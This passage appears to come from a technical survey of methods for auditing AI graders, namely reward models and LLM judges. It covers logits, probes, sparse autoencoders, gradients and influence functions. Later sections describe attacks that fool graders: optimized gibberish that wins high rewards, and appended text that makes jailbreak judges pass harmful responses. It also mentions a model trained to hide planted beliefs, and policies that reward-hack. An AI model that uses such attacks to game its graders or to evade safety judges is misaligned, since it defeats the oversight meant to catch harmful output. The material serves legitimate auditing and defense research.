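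Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, measured how reading a judge's verdict from its first-token probabilities distorts estimates of position bias, where a judge changes its choice when the same two answers appear in the opposite order. On a benchmark of difficult technical questions, three Qwen3 judges were told to reply with a single character, but failed to open with a verdict in one or both orders on 12% to 49% of pairs. On those pairs, swapping the answers reversed the first-token reading in 89.7% of cases, compared with 47.5% when the judges wrote their answers out in full. Nearly all the extra reversals came from the first-token reading defaulting to whichever answer appeared first. Accuracy barely changed in most tests, so a developer using first-token readings might notice nothing wrong even as an auditor using them greatly overstated position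 bias. A simple check is to measure how often the most likely first token is a verdict, which requires logits for the whole vocabulary and not just for the two verdict tokens.

Token probabilities are less informative when a judge reasons before it answers. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) points out that the reasoning has usually already determined the verdict, so the verdict token only copies the conclusion. A 99.9% probability on that token is weak evidence of whether the judge might have reasoned its way to the opposite verdict. Wang and colleagues saw the same narrowing in GPT-4o's marks, whose spread fell from about 10% of the scale to about 4% when the model wrote a short explanation first.

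When a judge reasons before giving its verdict, a small gap between the verdict logits is not a reliable sign that the verdict will reverse if the answers change order. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested this on four judges that reasoned briefly and then chose between two answers. The AUROC was 0.74 in the best case, Qwen3-8B, but only 0.52, close to chance, for Llama-3.1-8B. An auditor would learn more than the logit gap shows by running a reasoning judge several times on the same answer, with sampling switched on, and counting how often it gives each verdict. This requires only score access.

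Many commercial models do not offer logits. Developers have some reason to withhold them, since anyone who collects enough can work out part of a model's parameters.

### Values inherited from the base model

Logits have a less obvious use for reward models. In the earlier test of one-word answers to the "greatest thing ever" question, a reward model built on Google's Gemma ranked "Love" first and one built on Meta's Llama ranked "Freedom" first, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause of this difference in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*.

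Researchers tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of a question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. The answers were words from a psychologists' dictionary for two broad concerns: agency, meaning the pursuit of one's own goals ("success", "capability"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends"). For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for a Llama-based model.

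The results for a dictionary of moral terms were less clear. When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference on care reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher under both questions, which suggests that part of the effect comes from the words themselves and not from values.

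To find the source of the split, the team measured the probability that the language models the graders were built on, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, gave to 82 of the agency and communion nouns as answers. They found the same split in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions.

Checking a list of chosen words leaves open whether agency and communion are a large part of the difference between the two models or a small one. For that, Christian and colleagues turned the difference itself into a reward model. They ran the earlier formula for the ideal optimum of training, with its factor e^(β × score), in reverse. Given the probabilities before training (π₁) and after it (π₂), one can solve for the score:

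r(x, y) = (1/β) · ln(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)) + c(x)

The term c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it does not affect the ranking. The algebra works for almost any two models, even if neither was trained from the other. For example, Llama can be treated as the result of training Gemma on this "implicit reward". The highest-scoring words are then those with the highest probability under Llama relative to Gemma.

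In practice, the raw log-ratio goes wrong on tokens that neither model would ever say. The team therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities, p for the first model and q for the second, and called the result the mixture-weighted log-ratio:

MWLR = ½(p + q) · (ln q − ln p)

Two invented tokens show why the weight is needed:

| Token | p | q | ln q − ln p | MWLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
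| A word both models use | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| Junk | 0.000000000001 | 0.00000001 | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |

The junk token is the biggest difference between the models by raw ratio, although it would appear at most once in a hundred million answers. The weighting reduces it to nearly zero and leaves the real word at about 0.35.

The team tested the measure on a case with a known answer. They fine-tuned Gemma to reply with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and compared eight candidate measures on prompts left out of training. Four of the eight, including the MWLR, ranked all ten words in their top ten. The MWLR also worked when the prompt format differed from the one used in training. Swapping the two models only reverses its sign.

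The method ranked "Freedom" first among the 85,517 tokens shared by Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, with a score of 0.50. "Love" ranked second to last, at −0.39, just above a formatting mark. Nobody had specified agency or communion as concepts to search for. The ranking is noisy, since "That" and fragments such as "Un" and "Cur" also appeared near the top. But "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

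A matching pattern in the base model does not prove that the reward model inherited it, but retraining gives stronger evidence. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the two small base models, using identical preference data and settings, and scored every token in the vocabulary after every 1,000 training steps. With about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the two families was widest at the start, narrowed for the first third of training, and then leveled off. When they trained on 13,000 to 106,000 preferences from a different dataset, the gap shrank as the amount of data grew, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 preferences.

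That figure is not a safe general threshold. Reward models built on a third base, Qwen2.5-3B, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's did, and the gap between the Qwen-based and Llama-based models remained at the largest amount of data. Another team's reward models showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 preferences, though their training method was designed to preserve the base model's abilities and may have preserved its biases too.

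An auditor could use this to investigate the low scores for names of minority groups, since scores alone could not identify the cause. Christian and colleagues did not test those words, but if the base model's logits showed the same pattern, the base model would be a likely source. When the base model is public, the developer only needs to tell the auditor which model it used.

### Comparing logits before and after fine-tuning

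The same kind of comparison can show what fine-tuning put into a model. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run the original and the fine-tuned model on ordinary web text and subtract the logits of every token v after each stretch of text x:

Δ_v(x) = logit of v after fine-tuning − logit of v before

A model fine-tuned on cake recipes should give "cake" a slightly higher probability even in the middle of a sentence about something else. One way to detect this is to list the 100 tokens whose probability increased most after fine-tuning at each position in a text, then count which tokens appear most often across the lists. About 1,000 texts with 30 positions each are enough.

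Their hardest test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B from an auditing game, in which teams try to uncover an objective trained into a model. Its makers had taught it 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that they favor recipes containing chocolate, and had then trained it to conceal this. "AI" appeared on the list at about 60% of positions, "Kotlin" (a programming language) at 15% and "chocolate" at 12.5%. The top tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. Which tokens appeared depended on the text. Multilingual text brought up color words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems brought up "odds", which matched one about probabilities.

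The tokens indicate topics but don't show what the model believes about them. Kocher and colleagues could match "chocolate" to a belief because they had the list of 52 beliefs. An auditor without that list would have a lead to follow up with other tests, mixed in with words like "for" and "to" that the method also returned. Still, on a small model with false beliefs about baking, the method found more relevant tokens than one that compares activations, so deeper access does not always give a better result.

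The model in the auditing game encoded beliefs about graders but was not a grader. The method should also work on a judge fine-tuned from a known language model with the same vocabulary. It won't work on a standard reward model, which has no token logits. The method also needs logits for the entire vocabulary. Gulati and Wunder describe a commercial interface that returns only the 20 most likely tokens. Twenty tokens are usually enough to compute a yes/no gap but too few to count the 100 biggest changes at every position.

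## What internal activations reveal

An auditor who can read a grader's activations can investigate four questions that scores and logits leave at least partly open:

- Does the grader represent a property, such as correctness, that it fails to reward?
- Does it react to who wrote an answer?
- Does a judge's written reason match what drove its verdict?
- Which features of an answer make up its score?

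Suppose the toy grader also computes whether an answer cites a source, but gives the result a weight of 0. Adding a citation never changes the score, so no test based on scores can reveal that the grader detects citations. An auditor who found this in the activations could tell the developer that the grader can be made to reward citations by changing only that weight, without the new training that a grader unable to detect them would need.

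### Training a probe

The usual tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations. An auditor can build one as follows:

1. Collect answers with trusted labels for the property, such as correct or incorrect.
2. Run the grader on each answer, without changing the grader, and save the activations h at one layer, usually at the last token.
3. Split the answers into training, validation and test sets, keeping all answers to a prompt in the same set. Otherwise the probe can do well by recognizing prompts.
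4. On the training set, fit weights v and a constant b so that p = σ(v · h + b) is close to 1 when the property is present and close to 0 when it is absent. (σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry formula.)
5. Choose the layer on the validation set, then measure accuracy on the test set.
6. Repeat with shuffled labels, which should give chance accuracy, and with a classifier that sees only surface features such as length.

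In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained probes on 50 open judges. Their main test used LLMBar, a benchmark of answer pairs in which the worse answer looks better on the surface.

| Method of choosing the better answer | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdict, averaged over both answer orders | 45.6% |
| Always pick the shorter answer | 79.9% |
| Probe on the judge's activations | 84.6% |
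| Probe after removing surface features | 68.6% |
| The same probe with shuffled labels | 50.7% |

Much of the probe's lead over the verdict could come from length, since a rule that ignores content does almost as well as the probe. But the probe was still 68.6% accurate after the researchers removed the influence of nine surface features, including length and position. The activations therefore contain information about human preferences that the verdicts don't reflect. The researchers trained the probe on human labels, so its accuracy measures what a developer with such labels could recover. That information may never have been in a form the judge could use.

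Across eight benchmarks, the probe beat the judge's raw verdict by an average of 11.7 percentage points. The gain was large where surface features predicted the labels and close to zero elsewhere. The probe gave no gain on two further benchmarks, where judges marked one answer at a time against a rubric. An auditor can estimate in advance whether activations are worth requesting by training a classifier on answer length alone, which takes only text and labels. The classifier's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the probe's gain, and Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest 75% accuracy as a rough threshold. In reward models, they found that a reading from a middle layer had a rank correlation with human labels 0.2 to 0.3 higher than the final score did.

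A probe that works on one dataset can fail on the next. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two language models judge programs they had written themselves, and trained probes to predict whether each verdict was right. For gpt-oss-20b, on algorithmic puzzles, the probe's AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.57 for the probability of the verdict token. The same probe fell to 0.48, slightly worse than chance, on a benchmark of practical programming tasks. For Qwen3-Coder-30B the probe fell from 0.70 to 0.48, while the verdict's probability still managed 0.55. (Probes for detecting lies have similar trouble.)

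A good AUROC can be misleading when it pools answers to many problems, because a probe can achieve it by telling hard problems from easy ones. When Campos and colleagues trained probes on one programming language and tested them on another, Qwen3-Coder's probe had an AUROC of 0.67 when pooled and about 0.62 on pairs of verdicts about the same problem. A reward signal depends on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so auditors should report the within-prompt figure.

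### Reactions to who wrote the answer

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed how answers to 4,500 questions were presented but not the answers themselves, for example by putting "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of an answer or attributing it to an extremist. Seven judges scored the results from 1 to 10. The "GPT-2:" label lowered the mean score from Llama-3.1-8B by 0.38, and attribution to a negatively viewed social group lowered it by 0.94. The "GPT-4:" label made almost no difference. A note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered the score most, by 1.56 points.

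All of that is visible from scores, but the activations also let the researchers predict which individual answers a cue would affect. For three open judges, they compared activations with and without each cue to find the directions in which the cue shifted them. They then trained a simple classifier on the positions of Llama-3.1-8B's activations along these directions to predict whether a cue would lower an answer's score by at least one point. Its AUROC was 0.82 on three benchmarks left out of training. A language model that read only the text reached 0.63, but it had no training examples, so part of the gap may come from training rather than the activations. A more flexible classifier reached 0.93 on benchmarks included in training but only 0.75 on the new ones.

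If an auditor can query the judge, deleting the "GPT-2:" label and rescoring the answer is a simpler and more direct measurement. The classifier is more useful for cues that are hard to remove cleanly, such as tone, or for sorting through a large collection of past answers.

Self-preference, where a judge favors its own answers, is harder to isolate because those answers are sometimes better. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) separates biased votes from votes in which the judge's own answer deserved to win. Three of the four activation directions it tested could reverse 97% of the biased votes when added to the judge's activations, but some also reversed many of the deserved votes. A direction that seems to represent self-preference may therefore partly represent whether an answer is the judge's own.

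### Checking a judge's stated reasons

AI judges often explain their marks, but an explanation may not show how the judge arrived at the mark. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares AI judges with expert graders on students' mathematics, includes two cases in which the judge correctly named the student's key error but still gave too many marks.

An explanation can also omit what influenced the answer. Earlier experiments reviewed in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that language models often relied on a hidden cue to reach an answer but omitted it from their stated reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes one way to test for this in language models, though not in graders. The researchers insert into a model's reasoning a hint that leads it to drop an item from a list, then ask why the item is missing. Another model classifies each reply as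 disclosing the hint's influence, fabricating another reason, or evading the question.

An auditor could adapt this test to a judge without any access to its internals:

1. Submit an answer with and without the label "GPT-2:", several times each, and record the average marks and the explanations.
2. If the mark falls, check whether the explanation for the lower mark mentions the source of the answer.
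3. If it instead cites, say, weak arguments, compare it with the explanation for the higher mark. The arguments are identical in both versions, so they can't account for the difference.

Sorting explanations by whether they admit a hint's influence is error-prone. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may repeat a hint only to reject it, so a keyword search overcounts admissions. When its researchers had gpt-oss-20b look for explicit statements that a hint had influenced the answer, human annotators confirmed only 36% of the cases it flagged, compared with 80% of those GPT-4o flagged. They also argue that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, so silence about a cue is not proof of deception. For an AI judge, a changed mark combined with an explanation that cannot account for the change is stronger evidence.

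Activations are useful when the auditor has no edited version of an answer to compare with the original. A classifier like the one Xu and colleagues built could flag answers where the judge's internal state predicts a penalty for authorship but its explanation never mentions the author. They mostly studied judges that gave a score without reasoning first, so this use is untested.

### Splitting a score into features

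Probes find properties that an auditor has already chosen. A sparse autoencoder can suggest properties the auditor hasn't thought of, by rewriting activations as a small number of active features. Fitting one to a reward model works like this:

1. Run the reward model on a large amount of text and save the activations x at one layer.
2. Train an encoder that turns x into a much longer list of features and keeps only the K largest: z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)).
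3. Train a decoder at the same time to rebuild the activations, x̂ = W_dec z + b, so that the error ‖x − x̂‖² is as small as possible.
4. Label each feature by reading the passages that activate it. A language model usually writes the labels.
5. Multiply each feature's activity by its effect on the score.

If the autoencoder reads the last layer, the final step follows from the reward model's linear readout. As Nadaf (2026) sets out in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models,

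r ≈ Σ z_i (W · d_i) + constant

where W is the readout and d_i is the direction that the decoder assigns to feature i. If a flattery feature has an activity of 4 and W · d_i is 0.2, flattery contributes 0.8 to the score, as in the toy grader, and the auditor learns this from a single answer. W belongs to the weights tier. But since the score is a linear function of the last layer's activations, an auditor with both for a few thousand answers could solve for it.

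Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, made the sum exact by building the autoencoder into the reward model. Their design, SARM, cuts a Llama-3 model in half, puts a sparse encoder at the cut, and computes the score as

r = Σ z_i w_i

They trained the autoencoder on 50 million text sequences, using only the last token of each sentence. They then froze the encoder and trained the rest on about 80,000 human preferences. The version made from an 8-billion-parameter model has about 65,000 features, with at most 192 active at once. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional Llama-based reward model. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one of the same size lowered the score to 68.4.

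GPT-4o labeled the features. One labeled as harmful advice had a negative weight, and one labeled as calculations and programming had a positive weight. Another feature with a positive weight was labeled "ethical considerations", but the passages that activated it include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." An auditor who read only the label would miss that the grader may be rewarding a stock closing line.

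Zhang and colleagues tested whether features control the score by multiplying one safety feature's weight by a constant. Scores for good answers to safety prompts rose, and other scores hardly changed. This is partly arithmetic, because increasing feature i's weight, w_i, can only affect answers on which that feature is active. But the test also showed that the feature was active mainly on good answers to safety prompts, in a different dataset from the one used to select it.

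In the toy grader, a list of weights like SARM's would show the 6 for the rare phrase even if no sampled answer contained the phrase. However, the autoencoder can only learn a feature for a phrase that occurs in its own training text, and someone must find a passage that activates the feature in order to label it.

SARM requires the developer to build the reward model in this way from the start. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, instead fitted autoencoders to existing reward models, which they had trained from Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety preferences. They compared each feature's total activity on preferred answers (h⁺) and rejected answers (h⁻):

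s_i = (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻) / (h_i⁺ + h_i⁻ + C)

Here C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, which stops rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o rated how relevant the features with the largest differences were to safety, and gave 32 of them the top rating. Its ratings exactly matched human ratings for more than 80% of a sample of 500 features. Labels were again imperfect. The top-ranked feature's label describes harmful or discriminatory content, yet the feature was more active on preferred answers, perhaps because safe answers often mention the harm they refuse to assist.

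Shi and colleagues tested the 32 features by changing the training data. They used the features to find the preference pairs that most clearly favored safe answers, swapped the "preferred" and "rejected" labels in 5% of all pairs, and trained new reward models. The table gives accuracy on the original RewardBench.

| How they chose the pairs to swap | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
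|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swaps | 92.3% | 89.4% | 94.9% | 89.1% |
| At random | 92.8% | 84.1% | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| By the gap between scores | 77.7% | 57.5% | 81.1% | 54.5% |
| By safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% | 75.1% | 90.5% |

Choosing pairs by their safety features damaged safety but left chat intact, whereas choosing them by score damaged both. So the activations distinguished safety from general quality, which the scores could not. In the opposite experiment, removing the 4% of pairs that least favored safety raised the smaller model's safety accuracy to 94.2% and the larger one's to 96.5%. These experiments show that the features identify influential training data, but not that the original reward model computed its scores from those features. A simple text classifier might also have picked many of the same pairs, but the comparison didn't include one.

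Other work applies similar tools to known biases. *SteerRM* (2026) uses ready-made autoencoders to find which features of existing reward models respond to formatting. *BiasReducer* (2026) assigns features to length, sycophancy and confidence during training, because a sparse autoencoder's features don't come labeled with the properties they represent.

### Good reasoning or a complete answer?

A feature that separates good answers from bad ones may be responding to something much simpler than quality. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) tested this on their own method in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They fitted an autoencoder to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model and not a grader, as it processed 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from GRPO training. Some features separated the two groups cleanly, scoring 0.79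 on a scale where 1 means perfectly distinct clusters and 0 means none. All 16,384 features together scored 0.005.

Part of the 0.79 comes from choosing features that separate the groups and then testing them on the same groups. Among 16,384 features of pure noise, about 800 would pass a 5% significance test. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text showed no separation in the same solutions.

The remaining signal was mostly about whether the solution was complete, so "good reasoning" would have been the wrong label for these features. A simple classifier using word and phrase counts separated high-reward solutions from the others with an AUROC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out text. Length, a finished reasoning section and a boxed final answer were enough for 0.70. Of the high-reward solutions, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the others.

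This check needs only the text and the rewards. An auditor should run it before interpreting any feature, then compare only complete solutions.

### Important features that do not recur

If a feature reflects something real in a grader, a second autoencoder trained from a different random start should find it too. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that in many language models, the features that seemed most important were the least likely to recur. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

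Massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few positions and dimensions, can put up to 99.9% of all variation along one direction. Many different sets of features can add up to that direction, and each training run produces a different set. Each feature also has a component in other directions, which the rest of the set cancels. Deleting one feature breaks the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, so the feature looks important even though another training run may not produce it.

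The same direction inflates the usual measure of an autoencoder's quality, the share of variation it explains. If that direction holds 99.9% of the variation and the autoencoder reproduces it perfectly, failing to explain a third of the rest lowers the score by only about 0.03 percentage points. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variation but only 67% of the variation outside that direction.

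The remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of recurring features among the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Among all features, the share stayed between 44% and 68%, so an auditor should still train at least two autoencoders and rely on the features they have in common.

Delisle and Tan did not test graders, but SARM and SAFER use the same kind of autoencoder. SARM may be less exposed because it uses only the last token of each sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of the text cut the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share remained at 99.7%, which is a reason to take extra care with reward models built on Qwen.

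### Information that a grader does not use

A probe for citations on the toy grader would be 100% accurate, even though citations have a weight of 0. Real reward models can also hold a lot of information that doesn't affect the score. If the last layer has 4,096 numbers, the score depends on only one direction, which is set by the readout W. Changes along the 4,095 directions at right angles to it have no effect on the score, but a probe can use any of them. A probe at an earlier layer can also find information that later layers may or may not pass on.

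In the judges that Xu and colleagues studied, a classifier could detect from activations whether an answer carried a negative cue, with an AUROC of about 0.97, even when the cue had not changed the score. Predicting whether the cue would change the score was harder.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested whether the features a probe uses to tell true statements from false ones also affect the answers of a language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behavior reversed up to 27% of the model's answers. Deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe reversed 6%, and deleting as many random features reversed 1%.

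Attributing a score to parts of the model has a similar weakness. In one reward model, Nadaf found that the last layers contributed most to the sum that makes up the score, yet replacing their activations barely changed the score. Replacing the early layers' activations changed it a lot. He tested only one pair of answers per category, so the result is preliminary.

A failed probe does not prove that information is absent or unused. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. Activations in the middle layers influenced the count even though a linear probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, probes read the count accurately from activations that had no influence on the output. To find out which information a grader uses, an auditor has to change the activations and see whether the score changes.

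## What gradients and weights make searchable

Activations show what a grader computed about one particular answer. A gradient shows how the score would change if the answer changed slightly, so it tells an auditor which answers to try next. For the toy grader, the gradient with respect to its three features is

∂score / ∂(correct, flattering, rare phrase) = (2, 0.8, 6)

The auditor can compute this gradient on a single wrong answer that contains neither a compliment nor the phrase, and it still points to the phrase. Blind sampling needed about 300,000 answers for a 95% chance of including the phrase at least once.

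### From features to words

The toy grader makes this look too easy, because it takes "contains the rare phrase" as a ready-made input. A real grader takes tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers, its embedding. If e_i is the embedding of the token at position i, and e_v that of a possible replacement, then

change in score ≈ (e_v − e_i) · ∂r/∂e_i

One backward pass gives ∂r/∂e_i for every position and takes roughly as much compute as scoring a few answers. For a 200-token answer and a vocabulary of 128,000, these gradients can be used to estimate how r would change under each of 25.6 million single-token swaps.

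The estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing one word with another is not a tiny change. Casper and colleagues give this as the reason gradient search is harder on language models than on image models, where an attack can adjust a pixel slightly. In practice, auditors use the gradient to shortlist promising edits and then run the grader on them to get their actual scores. This can still fail if, for example, a grader responds only to a complete five-word phrase. Adding any one of the words would then leave the score unchanged, and the gradient would not help auditors find the phrase.

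Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested gradient guidance on events at least as rare as the toy grader's phrase. They used language models with one, two or four layers, not graders, and asked how often a random input would make a given token the model's top choice. They measured true frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, using about 4.3 billion samples. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would almost always have returned zero.

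The guided methods draw inputs from a tilted distribution q, in which promising inputs are more likely. They correct for the tilt by counting each hit as p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution. Suppose tilting raises the rare phrase's frequency from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Each hit then counts as 1/10,000. A thousand draws give about 100 hits, and 100 × 1/10,000 ÷ 1,000 gives the original frequency of one in 100,000.

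Both guided methods beat plain sampling. The linear method, which adds up the separate effects of individual tokens, did better on the smaller models. The other method takes the whole input into account and did better on the larger models, which Wu and Hilton attribute to more complex interactions between tokens. Reward models are much larger still, so the linear method may not work as well on them.

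A guided search can count only the triggering inputs it finds. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that for the rarest events a search over text often finds none and returns an estimate of zero. They work with activations instead and split a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one activation in ten passes the first threshold, and one in ten of those passes the second, six such stages reach one in a million. The method relies on an assumption about how activations are distributed, and the estimate is only as good as that assumption. Still, an auditor should treat a zero from text search as a failed search.

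### Which words earned the score

A matched pair doesn't show which words in an edit raised the score, but a gradient can divide the credit among the tokens in one pass. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) defines a token's attribution as its marginal effect on the reward, with a padding token as the neutral alternative. To first order, that is

attribution of token i ≈ (e_i − e_∅) · ∂r/∂e_i

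where e_∅ is the padding token's embedding. *Grad2Reward* (2026) does something similar for judges, using the gradient of the verdict's log-probability. Both methods were designed to give the policy finer feedback during training, and auditors would be borrowing them.

The linear estimate becomes inaccurate when a judge is nearly certain. In the toy judge from earlier, the logit gap F (the logit of "no" minus that of "yes") is 1 − score. A correct answer containing the rare phrase scores 8, so F is −7 and p(yes) is 1 / (1 + e^(−7)), or 99.9%. Removing the phrase would lower the log-probability of "yes" by 0.31, but the linear estimate is a drop of only 0.005, because the log-probability curve is almost flat there. Taking the gradient of F instead avoids the problem and gives −6, the phrase's full effect on the gap.

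For attribution, gradients mostly save time, because an auditor with unlimited queries could instead delete one token at a time and rescore the answer. This would take 500 queries for a 500-token answer, and it would measure the effect of each deletion, which gradients only estimate.

### From a score back to the labels

Tracing a reward model's behavior to the human choices that trained it is a different matter, since no number of queries will do it. An influence function estimates how giving one training example slightly more weight would change the trained model. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied the idea to preference data:

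I(d) = −∇L_val · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(d)

Here ℓ(d) is the Bradley-Terry loss on training pair d, and L_val is the loss on a small set of trusted pairs. Both gradients are with respect to the model's weights. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means the pair pushes the model away from the trusted choices.

Suppose a model has a single weight, r = w × flattering, and training settled on w = 0.8 because raters picked the flattering answer 69% of the time. The plain answer always wins in the trusted pairs, so ∇L_val is 0.69. H is 0.69 × 0.31, or 0.21. A label that favors flattery has ∇ℓ = −0.31 and an influence of +1.0, while one that favors the plain answer has ∇ℓ = 0.69 and an influence of −2.2. The auditor can use these scores to find the labels that taught the model to favor flattery, but only because the trusted pairs the auditor supplied penalize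 it.

The calculation requires the reward model's gradients and the labeled preference pairs, and a developer can provide the gradients but withhold the pairs. Min and colleagues trained 42 million parameters, far too many to compute an exact Hessian, so they approximated its inverse and compressed each pair's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

Two tests of the method used 15,000 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset. One flipped 6.56% of the labels to favor the longer answer, and the other flipped 4.17% to favor the more sycophantic one. Both then trained reward models from Llama-3-8B. Influence scores separated the flipped labels from the rest with an AUROC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for other scoring methods. As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. With trusted pairs from another dataset, the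 AUROC fell to 0.62.

The team also ran the length test on the original labels to look for real errors as well as planted ones. People re-examined the 100 most suspicious pairs and judged 47 of the labels wrong, 38 right and 15 ties. In a random 100 pairs, 13 labels were judged wrong. A high influence score is therefore a good reason to review a label, but doesn't justify discarding it without review.

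The evidence on tracing bias to labelers comes from a simulation in which an expert and a non-expert weighed correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity differently. Adjusting the non-expert's weights using influence scores computed against the expert's 432 pairs raised the two labelers' agreement by 15.8%. If a developer recorded who labeled each pair, an auditor could average the influence scores for each real labeler, though this is untested.

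In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) differentiated through the training process to learn a weight for each of about 156,000 preference pairs. They optimized the weights so that the resulting reward model did well on science, mathematics and coding questions. That model's loss on held-out questions was 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best method that scores examples and keeps the top ones. When they mixed in pairs that the data's publisher suspected of coming from bots, the learned weights on those pairs fell.

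They found that when influence functions kept only a small share of the data, the selection skewed toward longer answers, so an auditor using this method to look for length bias could introduce it. They also found that weights learned with a 0.5-billion-parameter model improved models of up to 7 billion parameters. This suggests that an auditor who has the preference data but not the grader could learn something about harmful labels from a small substitute model. However, a low weight would show only that a pair hurt performance on the chosen questions, not that its label was wrong.

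### Is there any input that fools it?

Random samples can bound how often a grader accepts wrong answers, which is an average. Whether it accepts any wrong answer at all is a question about the worst case. Finding one such answer proves that it does, but a failed search leaves the question open, because a better search might have succeeded. Worst cases matter more for a grader than for most models, because the policy's whole training is a search for high scores.

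A reward model can give random gibberish low scores and still give optimized gibberish very high ones. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) studied the reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. Random strings of tokens averaged −3.4 and never outscored GPT-5's answers, which averaged 17.5. Gibberish optimized with one method averaged 33.6 and outscored GPT-5's answers 97.6% of the time. Gibberish optimized with another method averaged 43.8 and outscored them 100% of the time.

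Their search used only scores, which counts against a 2024 prediction by Casper and colleagues that black-box searches would probably miss failures that look like gibberish. The search required a whole reinforcement-learning run, with 512 scored answers for every update. If a developer capped an auditor's queries, the auditor could not run a search like this, and a gradient would be much more useful.

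Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, also trained an adversary on scores. The adversary succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, which gave high scores to answers without punctuation or with random text in the middle. The researchers added about 1,000 such answers to the training data as rejected examples, retrained, and repeated. After two rounds their attack no longer worked, and policies could train for three times as many steps before reward hacking began. The longer training is better evidence of a real repair than the failed attack, because a grader can learn to resist one attack and remain vulnerable to others.

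*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of levels of access. It is a small study of judges that decide whether a model's response is harmful. Such judges usually score evaluations, but they could also serve as graders. Every attack added text to the response and left the harmful text unchanged.

| Attack on a dedicated safety classifier | Harmful responses it then passed |
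|---|---|
| Fixed harmless-looking text | 3.4% |
| Search guided by the judge's probabilities | 1 of 15 |
| Search guided by gradients | 21 of 30 |

The gap between the last two rows overstates the benefit of gradients, because the probability-guided search could only combine pieces from a fixed library, while the gradient-guided search could add any tokens. Fixed text, with no search, was enough to fool three general-purpose language models acting as judges on 57% to 100% of the harmful responses they had caught. An auditor should therefore try simple attacks first and ask for gradients if those fail.

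White-box access also lets an auditor search over activations, which are continuous, so the search doesn't have to jump between words. Casper and colleagues argue that withstanding such attacks gives stronger assurance about a model than withstanding text attacks alone. A successful attack is less informative, because there may be no text that produces those activations.

### Backdoors that survive inspection

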